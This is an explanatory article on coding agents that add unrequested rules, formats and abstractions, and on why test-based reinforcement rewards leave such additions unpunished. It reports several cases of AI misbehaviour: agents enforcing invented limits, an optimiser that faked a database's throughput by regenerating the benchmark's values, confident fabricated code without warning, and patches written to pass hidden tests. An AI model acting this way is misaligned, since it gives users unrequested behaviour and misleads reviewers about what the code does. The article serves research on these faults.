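# Invented requirements and needless complexity in code written by language models

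## What counts as an invented requirement or needless complexity

Large language models write code from instructions in ordinary language. Some return code for a person to paste in, while others work as coding agents, which read and edit a project's files and run commands to finish a programming task. The result is usually a patch, a set of changes to existing code. Patches that run can still have two faults. The model may have followed a requirement that nobody gave it, such as a limit, an old data format to support or a failure to guard against, or it may have written more code than the task needs.

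Identifying either fault requires knowing what the software should do. A requirement is something the software must do or respect that can be traced to a person, a document, a law or an existing dependency (software that the program relies on or that relies on it). The specification is the written statement of the requirements, anything from a one-line request to a formal document. Specifications are incomplete. An underspecified request leaves open a choice that the program must make, and an implicit requirement is an unwritten rule that the surrounding code, the users or the law support.

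An invented requirement is a rule that the code enforces but no source supports. Tests and reviewers can enforce invented requirements too. Needless complexity is code that a programmer could remove or simplify without breaking any requirement.

### A constructed example

Suppose a small shop keeps its orders in a program that staff run by typing commands, and that typing `orders list` prints every order. The owner asks a coding agent to add a `--since DATE` option that lists orders placed on or after a date. An option is an extra word after the command that changes what it does, so `orders list --since 2026-03-01` should leave out everything before March. If the program is written in the language Python, the shortest patch takes three lines:

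```python
parser.add_argument("--since", type=date.fromisoformat)

if args.since:
    orders = [o for o in orders if o.placed_on >= args.since]
```

The first line converts the typed text into a date and goes where the program reads its options. The other two keep the orders from that date onward and go where the program builds its list.

The agent's patch does this, but it also rejects any date more than 365 days in the past. It accepts two additional date formats, which a code comment labels "legacy". It also adds an abstract filter class and builds the date filter on it.

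The 365-day limit is an invented requirement. The owner asked for orders on or after a date and set no limit on the date. A plausible reason for a limit, such as that a long list might be slow to print, is not a source for the requirement. The same lines might be right if the shop moved orders out of the database after a year, because a list going back further would be incomplete without any warning.

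The abstract class is needless structure. An abstract class is a template from which programmers derive working versions, and it is useful when a program has several parts of the same shape. This program has only one filter, and for any given date it prints the same orders with or without the class. Models can also use too little structure. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) reports that projects written wholly by models can look simple because they lack useful abstractions. If the shop's program already built its customer and price filters on a shared class, a new filter built the same way would fit the surrounding code.

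Rejecting a mistyped date is a legitimate implicit requirement. If a clerk types `--since 2026-13-01`, both patches stop with an error, and the short one needs no extra code for this because the conversion in its first line fails. A program that ignored the bad date and printed every order would mislead the clerk, who would take the full list for a filtered one. The purpose of the option therefore supports rejecting the date, and so does the rest of the program if it rejects bad input elsewhere.

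It is harder to tell whether the legacy formats, such as 31/12/2025 and 31.12.2025, are a requirement. The option is new, so no old command can depend on it. But another option in the same program might take dates with slashes, or the staff might copy dates from a spreadsheet that uses these formats. Finding out requires searching the code and asking the owner. If there is such a habit, the formats are an implicit requirement. If the search and the question reveal none, the formats are an invention that can cause errors, since a clerk used to American dates will read 03/04/2026 as March.

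### The test is the source

The four cases differ in what source supports the rule. Neither how sensible the rule sounds nor whether it appears in the request is enough to tell them apart.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the intent of the stakeholders, the people with authority to judge the software, from the recorded requirements, which only approximate that intent. In the paper's terms, an agent hallucinates a requirement when it behaves as if the record contained a rule that the intent does not support. The paper's examples are a data store that deletes entries older than thirty days and a payment system that silently drops duplicate refund requests, when nobody had asked for either. The record itself does not change, so a person who rereads the specification will not find the new rule.

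They measure against intent because written requirements leave out what everyone takes for granted. An automated optimiser used by Krentsel and colleagues reported about six times the throughput for a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name, but it did not store the values. It regenerated the speed test's predictable values on demand. The requirements had never stated that a store must keep what its clients put in it. People often find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind it, and a strict reading of the request would exclude many rules that its author would immediately defend. Security rules are a common example. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a task to read a configuration file, in which the human-written solution used a safe loading function and the model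 used an unsafe one. The paper counts this as a violation even though the task description did not mention safety, because developers tend to leave such expectations out.

Checking code against intent cannot be automated, because intent has no authoritative written form. The evidence for a rule is always indirect, such as a line elsewhere in the code, a contract, or a colleague's answer. Failing to find a rule's source is weaker evidence than finding it, because the source may be in an email that neither the agent nor the reviewer has seen. It is therefore reasonable to ask whoever adds a rule to point to its source, rather than ask the reader to prove that none exists.

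Aviation software has worked this way for a long time. Traceability is the ability to link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide to the main standard for airborne software, describes how every requirement leads to code and tests, and every line of code and every test leads back to a requirement. According to the 2012 comparison *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, the standard introduced the term "extraneous code" for code without such a link. The term covers code that is present because of an error, whether or not it ever runs, and the general rule is to remove it. The 365-day limit and the class would both fall under that term.

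Even in this strict setting, some code is hard to classify. *Dead Code Exclusion*, a page of NASA's software handbook, lists checks on a function's inputs as a type of unnecessary or unreachable code when no other part of the system ever passes a bad input. The same page also describes these checks as something a properly developed function does. Programmers use the term defensive code for checks, fallbacks and error handling that cover cases that may never occur. Whether a check is needless depends on whether the case it covers can occur, which again is a matter of evidence.

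Two other terms describe extra changes by their relation to the task. Scope creep means changes beyond what was asked, such as an unrequested `--until` option. Over-editing means fixing a problem correctly but changing more code than the fix requires, such as rewriting a whole function to correct one character. To measure either, researchers often compare a model's patch with a reference patch, which is a known solution, usually written by a human. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to sort extra changes into five causes, one of which, "overengineered", would cover the filter class.

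### Faults that look similar

A missed requirement is the reverse of an invented one. A source supports the rule, but the code does not follow it. If the owner had also asked for the option to work when exporting orders to a file, and the agent did not change the export, that would be a missed requirement.

An ordinary bug is a failed attempt at the right thing. If the short patch used `>` instead of `>=`, the program would drop orders placed on the date itself. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) offers a practical way to tell such errors from hallucinations, which is to ask whether perfect debugging would fix the program without changing the libraries, algorithms and claims it relies on. Debugging would fix the wrong comparison sign in this way. The 365-day check has nothing to debug because it does exactly what its code describes, so the only fix is to delete it.

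A call to a software library that does not exist reflects a false belief about the world rather than about what anyone wants, so Krentsel and colleagues separate it from invented requirements. The two also come to light in different ways. Willison (2025) points out in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that an invented function produces an error as soon as the code runs. The 365-day limit produces no error, and the owner learns of it when someone asks for orders from two years ago.

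An invented requirement can also cause a failure that test results record as a missed requirement. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) examines agents that consider a way to meet a stated requirement but then settle on an approach that does not meet it, for a reason they find acceptable. In its example, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries (tables of names and values) into structured objects. The agent made a choice in order to keep a certain error, which nothing in the task called for, and that choice broke a requirement the task did state. The patch failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task counted as failed.

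The people or programs that judge the code can make the same mistake. A reviewer who rejects the three-line patch because it has no upper limit on the range has invented a requirement. This is a false rejection, meaning that correct code is judged to fail its requirements. A reviewer who passes the patch with `>` in it makes a false acceptance. Hidden tests, which grade the code but are never shown to the model, can also contain invented requirements. For example, a test might require an error message wording that no source specifies.

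### Where the taxonomies of code hallucination put them

Researchers have classed many of these faults as "hallucination", a term borrowed from text generation, where it covers output that contradicts the source (intrinsic) or cannot be verified from it (extrinsic). *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) applies this distinction to software design, with invented class hierarchies as an example. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no universally accepted scheme for code. Some definitions, including the one in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), centre on software components that do not exist. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for confident but unfounded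 output and concedes that this is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake.

The larger studies look for conflicts. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a code hallucination as an explicit semantic conflict between the code and established facts, which include the user's requirements. Annotators went through 3,120 programs by five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and found 1,212 hallucinated snippets. Of these, 39.60% involved conflicts with the requirements, 34.90% wrong knowledge and 25.50% inconsistency within the code. Zhang and colleagues studied six older or smaller models and attribute 43.53% of hallucinations to conflicts with the task. They divide the functional ones into wrong functionality and missing functionality, with no class for extra functionality.

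These schemes do not group the example's three additions together. The 365-day limit conflicts with the request, but only for dates more than a year back, so an annotator would record wrong behaviour and not that the model had made up a rule. The legacy formats do not conflict with the request, since every date that should work still works. The class does not change the output. Its nearest label in Liu and colleagues' scheme is "useless statements", at 6.60%, which covers lines that never run or have no effect on the result, whereas the lines of the filter class run and do the filtering, only by a longer route. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey that merges earlier schemes, puts departures from the explicit requirements under functional correctness and unnecessary code under code quality, so the limit and the class fall in different branches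 even though the same patch introduced both.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) has a category for unprompted additions, called "non-prompted consideration". The study examined 333 faulty programs written by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, all long superseded. In one example, Codex had to return a list of a program's option names but sorted them first, which nobody had requested and which made the result wrong. The category accounted for 8.15% of all the labels assigned, and for 11.76% of those assigned to Codex, the strongest of the three models. The sample contained only code that had failed its tests, so this program would have been left out if the tests had ignored the order of the names, even though the sorting would still have been unrequested.

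Newer work still has no separate category for invented requirements. The scheme of Dasu and colleagues counts dropping a constraint as "task substitution" but has no category for adding one. *Wink* (2026), which classifies the misbehaviour of coding agents in actual use, comes closer with a category for unrequested changes. That category covers everything the user did not ask for, so a made-up business rule and a stray edit to an unrelated file get the same label. Schemes based on conflict also miss any addition that doesn't conflict with something, so published hallucination rates are a poor guide to how often models invent requirements.

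### How one fault brings the other

An invented rule usually needs code to enforce it. The 365-day limit needs a constant, a comparison and an error message, and a diligent agent will also add a test and a sentence in the manual. All of this is needless complexity by the definitions above, because the shop could delete it without breaking any requirement. The limit can also lead to more code later, since somebody may want an option to override it.

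Each fault also occurs without the other. The filter class adds complexity but no invented rule, since it imposes nothing on the user. An agent can also invent a rule without adding complexity. Suppose the program already keeps a list called `active_orders`, which omits cancelled orders, and the agent filters that list instead of `orders`. This adds no length or unnecessary lines to the patch, but it excludes cancelled orders, which the owner never asked the agent to do.

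## How a gap in the request becomes an invented rule

The shop owner's request for a `--since` option did not mention how far back a date may go. A person can leave such a point open, but a program has to do something with every date that a clerk types. The 365-day limit could have grown out of that gap in five steps:

1. The request leaves a choice open. The owner does not say what should happen to very old dates.
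2. The program has to settle it. It will either accept a date from 2019 or reject it.
3. The model settles it the way similar code does. If much of the reporting code it learned from caps the range of a query, a cap is a likely thing for it to write.
4. The agent writes the choice down. Its plan gets a line such as "reject dates older than 365 days", and a comment and a test repeat it.
5. Later steps read that line as if it came from the owner. When the agent writes the manual, or a second agent reviews the patch, the limit looks like part of the job.

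The evidence for this account is uneven. Requests obviously leave open choices that programs must settle, so that part needs no experiment. Experiments support the idea that a model's earlier text changes its later work, but they did not follow an invented business rule from a plan into code. The idea that models pick whatever is common in similar code is inferred from the patterns in their mistakes.

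### Settling the open choice

Filling a gap in the request is sometimes necessary. The three-line patch accepts dates only in the form 2026-03-01, although the owner named no format, because the program has to read some format. A maximum age is different, since the program works without one. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents incomplete client requirements, makes a similar distinction. Its instructions tell the agent to choose a reasonable implementation for details the client left out, but not to "invent additional mandatory rules".

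Agents seem to leave many of these choices out of their planning. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what three coding agents worked out before coding with a checked list of what each task called for. Claude Code, averaged over six models, covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex covered 65.6% of the points about where to edit and 37.1% of those about constraints and validation, while OpenCode covered 43.8% and 24.8%. These figures don't measure how many constraints the agents invented, but they do suggest that agents often settle limits and edge cases while writing the code, too late for anyone reviewing the plan to object.

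Researchers can ask a model what it is assuming. In 2025 Jahan and Wang, in *How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?*, did this with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that come with tests. For each exercise they asked the model to name up to three further pieces of information that would help, and to state its current assumption about each. In a separate request they asked it for the code. Their abstract names the model as GPT-4o, but their method section identifies it as the smaller GPT-4o mini. Seventeen of the 164 programs failed their tests, and Jahan and Wang sorted the failures by hand:

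| Cause of the failure | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong assumption that the model had listed | 4 | Asked to sort numbers by the sum of their digits, it ignored minus signs |
| A wrong assumption that it had not listed | 3 | Asked to split a text into words, it allowed an empty word after a final comma or space |
| A correct assumption that the code did not follow | 5 | It listed the Fibonacci number for 0 as 0, but the code treated 0 as an error |
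| A mistake in carrying out a clear instruction | 5 | Asked for the largest matching index, it returned the smallest |

Jahan and Wang attribute 71% of the failures to assumptions, which is the sum of the first three rows. Only seven of the 17, or 41%, came from a wrong guess about what the exercise required. The model also stated its assumptions in one request and wrote the code in another, so the code may never have been based on the list. In the Fibonacci case, rejecting 0 contradicts the model's own list. The study also leaves out the assumptions behind the 147 programs that passed, and an invented rule can remain in such a program if no test checks it.

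So a model can often name the open question when asked, but may otherwise just write the code. Dasu and colleagues tested an extreme case, using 270 requests that no program could satisfy, for instance because they named a package that was never published or set two contradictory conditions. They tested 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters. In 54% of the responses, the models produced code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible. They refused or pointed out the problem in 31%, and gave some other sound answer, such as correcting a misspelled name, in the remaining 15%.

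Most of the unfounded code came without a warning. Dasu and colleagues classed 66% of the hallucinated responses as confident fabrication, meaning complete code with no caveat. Another 19% were hedged compliance, where the model warned that something might not exist or work but supplied the code anyway. In 13%, the model solved a different task without saying so. These shares are approximate because a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of the outcomes but only 67% of the finer behaviours.

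The 54% comes from requests that contain an impossibility rather than a gap, so it doesn't measure how often models invent requirements. It is an average over models that ranged from 23% to 90%, none of them a closed frontier model. The hedged responses are the most relevant because they show that a model can describe the problem and still go ahead. "Models are trained to always say something," the computer scientist Michael Pradel explains in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*.

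Dasu and colleagues also found a hallucination rate of 64% when a request opened as a routine documentation job and about 43% when it read like a question from a learner or a colleague. They estimated the difference at 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves. If the wording does have an effect, coding agents face a higher risk of hallucination because they mostly receive their work as routine tasks.

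### Where the filling comes from

Invented package names show best what models write when they lack a fact. A package is a published library that programmers install by name. A made-up name is not an invented requirement, but it is especially useful for research because a program can check it against public registries, which list every real name.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 responses to Python and JavaScript questions from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names in them against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the names did not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. At least one invented name appeared in 2.2% to 3.4% of responses. The models answered from memory, and an agent that can search a registry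 might do better.

These rates are close to those of the better models two years earlier. In a 2025 study that used the same questions, Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model in Churilov's group, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least among leading models.

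Models often invent the same package names. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models produced. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. One is that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and several companies train their models on the same tutorials. The other is that models extend naming conventions too far, as when they try to install `@ember/service`, which follows the usual pattern for a JavaScript package but exists only as part of a larger one.

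Models show a similar regularity when they write in the programming language Rust. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on 2,794 tasks and found that the rate of invented packages varied little with the model's family, size or settings. They also identified four recurring patterns, which they interpreted as structured confusions. Rust refers to packages and parts of packages in much the same way, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

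These results fit the idea that a model fills a gap with something typical. A 365-day cap would be an example, plausible because so much real code has similar limits. But neither study looked at requirements, so extending their results to invented rules is a guess. A direct test would compare how often a model invents a particular rule with how often that rule appears in its training data, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most models.

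Checks for invented package names can also count real ones by mistake. An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but the November revision lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The largest correction involved Python packages that are imported under a different name from the one used to install them, which the earlier check had counted as inventions. A reviewer who cannot find the source of a business rule can similarly mistake a real rule for an invented one, and has no complete public list to check.

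### How a guess becomes a premise

Once an agent has made a choice, it reasons from it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* describes this formally. When an agent commits to an implementation, it holds a set of premises that includes both what it took from the task description and what it concluded while working. The agent accepts an implementation if it meets the requirement under those premises. The set doesn't distinguish the client's statements from the agent's own conclusions, so an implementation can be consistent with all the premises and still break the task. This is a definition, not a measurement, but it describes the cattrs failure well, where the agent committed to its choice before writing any code.

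Once the code exists, people also find it difficult to tell which assumptions came from the developer, according to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026).

The largest body of evidence comes from conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) cut 600 complete instructions, including 100 programming problems, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models also received each instruction whole, and once more as a list of all the pieces in a single message. Scores were an average of 39% lower when the pieces arrived one at a time than when the instruction was whole. On the programming problems, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100. Scores with the list were 95.1% of those for the whole instruction, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

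On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first offered a complete solution in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suspect that a premature solution contains guesses that conflict with what the user says later. The comparison cannot prove this, because the two groups of conversations may contain different problems.

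In another experiment in the same paper, Laban and Hayashi ended some of the piecemeal conversations with a message that repeated every piece of the instruction. Averaged over four kinds of task, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when given the same pieces in a fresh conversation. In both cases it had the full instruction in one message, so the 14-point gap suggests that the earlier exchange, which was still in context and included the model's own attempts, lowered its score.

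Correct programs were also longer when the model received the instruction piece by piece in a conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that they averaged 850 characters, against 668 when the model received the whole instruction at once. They attribute the extra 27% to earlier assumptions that the model never removed. That explanation would link invented rules directly to needless code, but repeated patching can lengthen a program even when every earlier guess was right.

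In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They recorded piecemeal conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Then they replayed the user's messages with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required the model to call the right functions, and fell by 13.3 points on programming. In programming, the earlier replies presumably contain useful work, such as a draft of the program, which is lost along with any bad guesses.

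Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates the effect, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and a model's answers vary from run to run anyway. A control on the small model Qwen3-14B compared edited replays with unedited ones. Of 219 replacements, 57 improved the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference. Earlier replies therefore affect later work, sometimes for the better. The experiment did not sort the replies by content, so it doesn't show whether invented rules caused the worse results.

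Newer models still perform worse in such conversations, though not all do. In the same experiments, the loss ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports drops of up to roughly 30% when users change their minds. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, finds at least one that kept nearly all of its performance. All these studies use conversations with a user, whereas coding agents often work for long stretches without user input. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) finds that these agents build on their own unnoticed mistakes from one request to the next.

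In the study by Dasu and colleagues, models went along with unsatisfiable requests 94% of the time when the request named a JavaScript package that did not exist, but only 14% of the time when it misspelled the name of a real package. The models were much better at catching errors that were visible in the text. A line in a plan such as "reject dates older than 365 days" has no visible flaw, so there is little reason to expect a model to question it at a later step.

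### Constraints added to a complete request

A model can also add a constraint when the request has no gap at all. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, showed this with a colouring puzzle. In one version, eight people will each wear a red, green, blue or yellow shirt to a party, and no two friends may wear the same colour. The prompt lists every friendship and asks whether a valid choice of shirts exists. A second version states the same puzzle mathematically, with numbered points and lines between them.

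Heyman and Zylberberg tested six reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and DeepSeek-R1. In most of the errors, a model declared a solvable puzzle impossible. Where the models' reasoning or explanations were detailed enough to check, Heyman and Zylberberg found friendships that the prompt had not listed. Each extra friendship adds a constraint, which can make a solvable puzzle impossible.

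To see how much this explained, they counted how many of the wrong "impossible" answers would have been right if the invented links had been real. The count was 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview on the party version and 33 of 39 for DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematical version, but only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini Beta on its low-effort setting.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg added a test that did not depend on that reasoning. They had noticed that the models most often invented a link between the last two items, such as George and Heather in the party version. They built 400 solvable puzzles that lacked this link and would be impossible with it. Nearly all the models made more errors on these than on a comparison set of equally dense puzzles. This is good evidence that the invented links caused wrong answers.

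The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a colouring puzzle is very different from a shop's order list. Still, these prompts had no gaps, so the gap-filling account does not explain what the models invented here. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that the models may not properly separate the information in the prompt from the less reliable information in their own reasoning. If so, the last of the five steps would be happening within a single answer. The problem is also older than reasoning models. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024), GPT-4 had to check finished colourings, and it typically picked two points of the same colour and claimed a link between them that was not in the prompt.

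### The Greenhouse ticket

An agent's proposal can become an instruction when a person approves it. Jochen Lillich, a former operations engineer, describes a case in *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (Monospace Mentor, August 2026). He was building Greenhouse, a small interactive website, and left most of the coding to an agent. After connecting the site to the streaming service Twitch, the agent proposed a follow-up ticket (a written work item) to make the connection more resilient. The ticket called for a "durable subscription ownership record", a "cleanup tombstone" and "operation fencing". These terms come from distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines and must handle failures between them.

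Lillich liked the idea of resilience and approved the ticket, although he says he did not understand a word of it. The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent reviewed the result and found too many flaws to save it. He then told the agent to break the work into smaller pieces. A few hours later he had a large amount of new code with tests, including a routine for the case in which Twitch issues an access token but the site fails to store it. He asked for a review of whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it. The answer, as he summarized it, was "Heck no", and he had lost a day to the work.

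When Lillich asked where it had gone wrong, the agent replied that its own distributed-systems language had pushed it towards protections far beyond what Greenhouse needed. It added that it had known the site was not safety-critical but had not let this limit the design. This reply is weak evidence that the model treated its own words as a requirement. The agent produced it afterwards, in answer to a question that already assumed a mistake, and a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The order to split up the work, which Lillich calls a big mistake, is another possible cause. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to give the agent the same job in plain words and see whether it built something simpler.

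The parts that Lillich could observe are better evidence. The elaborate design was in the ticket before any code existed, and a person with the authority to reject it approved it. Anyone who later traced the token routine back to its source would find an approved ticket and might stop there. But the approval was not based on any need of the website's users, and the person who gave it could not have said what he was approving.

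### How often this happens

None of these studies measures how often models invent requirements in everyday coding. Churilov can report a percentage because the registries define what exists. To measure invented requirements, researchers would have to collect ordinary requests, list the rules each resulting patch enforces, and ask the requesters which of those rules they wanted or would accept. The figure would also depend on whether they counted rules or patches, since one patch can contain several invented rules. Tambon and colleagues report the closest figure so far, for unprompted additions, but it covers only failed programs written by superseded models.

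## Why grading by tests leaves extra code unpunished

A habit of adding unrequested limits or classes can survive training if it never lowers the model's score. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the results. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a standard recipe" to reward an agent only if its patch passes every test.

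*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes one such recipe. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. When the agent stops, the training system copies the tests into the sandbox and runs them. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. No second model judges the code, and the reward doesn't depend on the steps the agent took.

Suppose the shop owner's request for a `--since` option were one of these training tasks, and every test used a date within the past month. The three-line patch would score 1, and so would the long patch with its 365-day limit, extra date formats and filter class. If a test used a date from two years ago, the long patch would score 0, but only because of the limit. The filter class does not affect the program's output, so no test of that output could lower the score for it.

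*Rufus-Air* uses a training method called GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at the same task. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5, and every passing attempt scores 0.5 above it, whether the patch has three lines or sixty. If all 16 pass, the recipe drops the task from that round because the scores don't differ, leaving nothing to learn from. A model that already solves a task every time therefore gets no signal to solve it with less code.

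In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that this kind of training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. A needless class in a patch that passes is reinforced as much as the code that made the tests pass. This makes the training signal noisy, but it doesn't by itself favour extra code. The same class also appears in failing attempts, where training makes it less likely. If the class has no effect on the tests, the increases and decreases should roughly cancel out, and the model would add needless code about as often as before.

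Tests also miss a lot of behaviour that matters. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 patches written by models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. An agent wrote new tests from each task's description, and the study kept only those that the reference patch passed. By this standard, 34.4% of the patches broke a requirement of their task. The figure doesn't count additions that break nothing, which could be in any of the remaining patches.

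Some training methods do penalise size. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair programs, subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, up to a cap. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalises an agent for writing more than 2,048 tokens (word fragments) in one turn, but the agent can still build up a long patch over many turns. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such rewards, explains that correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete, and that a single number captures them poorly.

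### Guessing against asking

Test-based grading also affects what a model does with an underspecified request. Suppose the owner did not say whether the list should include cancelled orders, and the model's best guess has a probability *p* of matching the hidden tests. If it writes the program, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If the model stops to ask the owner, there is no working option to test, and it scores 0. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6, and even a guess with a 5% chance does better on average than asking.

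Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", then declining to answer is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Declining always scores 0, while at least one of the possible answers has some chance of scoring 1. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which gives models real problems from open-source Python projects and grades their patches with hidden tests. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), explicitly lists requests for clarification among the responses that earn no credit.

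Penalizing wrong answers can make asking a better choice than guessing. If an error loses *L* points, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). For a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. The 60% guess about cancelled orders is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so asking, which is worth 0, is better.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule changes the apparent value of a method for reducing errors. The method had a model answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold its answer if the two versions disagreed. When only correct answers earned credit, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. When each question stated that declining to answer would earn half credit, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, the method raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude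 Opus 4.5 showed the same reversal. A developer who picks methods by accuracy alone would reject this method.

Unlike that experiment, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) retrained models, giving partial credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of correct ones, especially in larger models. The study did not test this on code, so a similar effect in coding agents is only a reasonable expectation.

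The theory also applies only partly to invented requirements. Kalai and colleagues define an error as something that can be judged from the prompt and the response alone, and they exclude misunderstandings of what a user had in mind. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model assumes mobile phones. Their account of how errors arise in early training therefore doesn't cover a wrong guess about what the shop wants. The scoring argument still applies, because it needs only a grader that gives no credit for asking a question. Such a grader also gives no credit for disclosing an assumption, so a patch whose final message reads "I assumed that cancelled orders count" scores the same as one that includes them without saying so.

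### Hidden tests that check unstated details

So far, extra code has not lowered the score. It can also raise the score if the hidden tests check something that the request left out. Suppose the tests for `--since` use a single date format that the request does not name, with a 60% chance of 2026-03-01, 30% of 31/12/2025 and 10% of 31.12.2025. A patch that reads only the most likely format has a 60% chance of passing. Adding the second format raises this to 90%, and adding the third raises it to 100%. The highest-scoring patch therefore includes the "legacy" formats, which the owner would call an invention.

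A program can cover several interpretations only when they are compatible. It can read three date formats, but it can't both accept and reject an order date from two years ago. Hidden tests of this kind could therefore encourage optional parameters, alternative names and extra formats, but they do not explain a restriction such as the 365-day limit.

Tests that enforce unstated details are common in at least one important benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems that remained after engineers screened out unfair ones in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular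 implementation that the description did not specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not mention.

Together these make up 75 of the audited problems, or 54.3%. This figure counts problems, not individual tests. The share in the full benchmark is probably lower, because the audited problems were ones that models found hard. But even if the other 362 problems had no such tests, the 75 would make up 15% of the benchmark.

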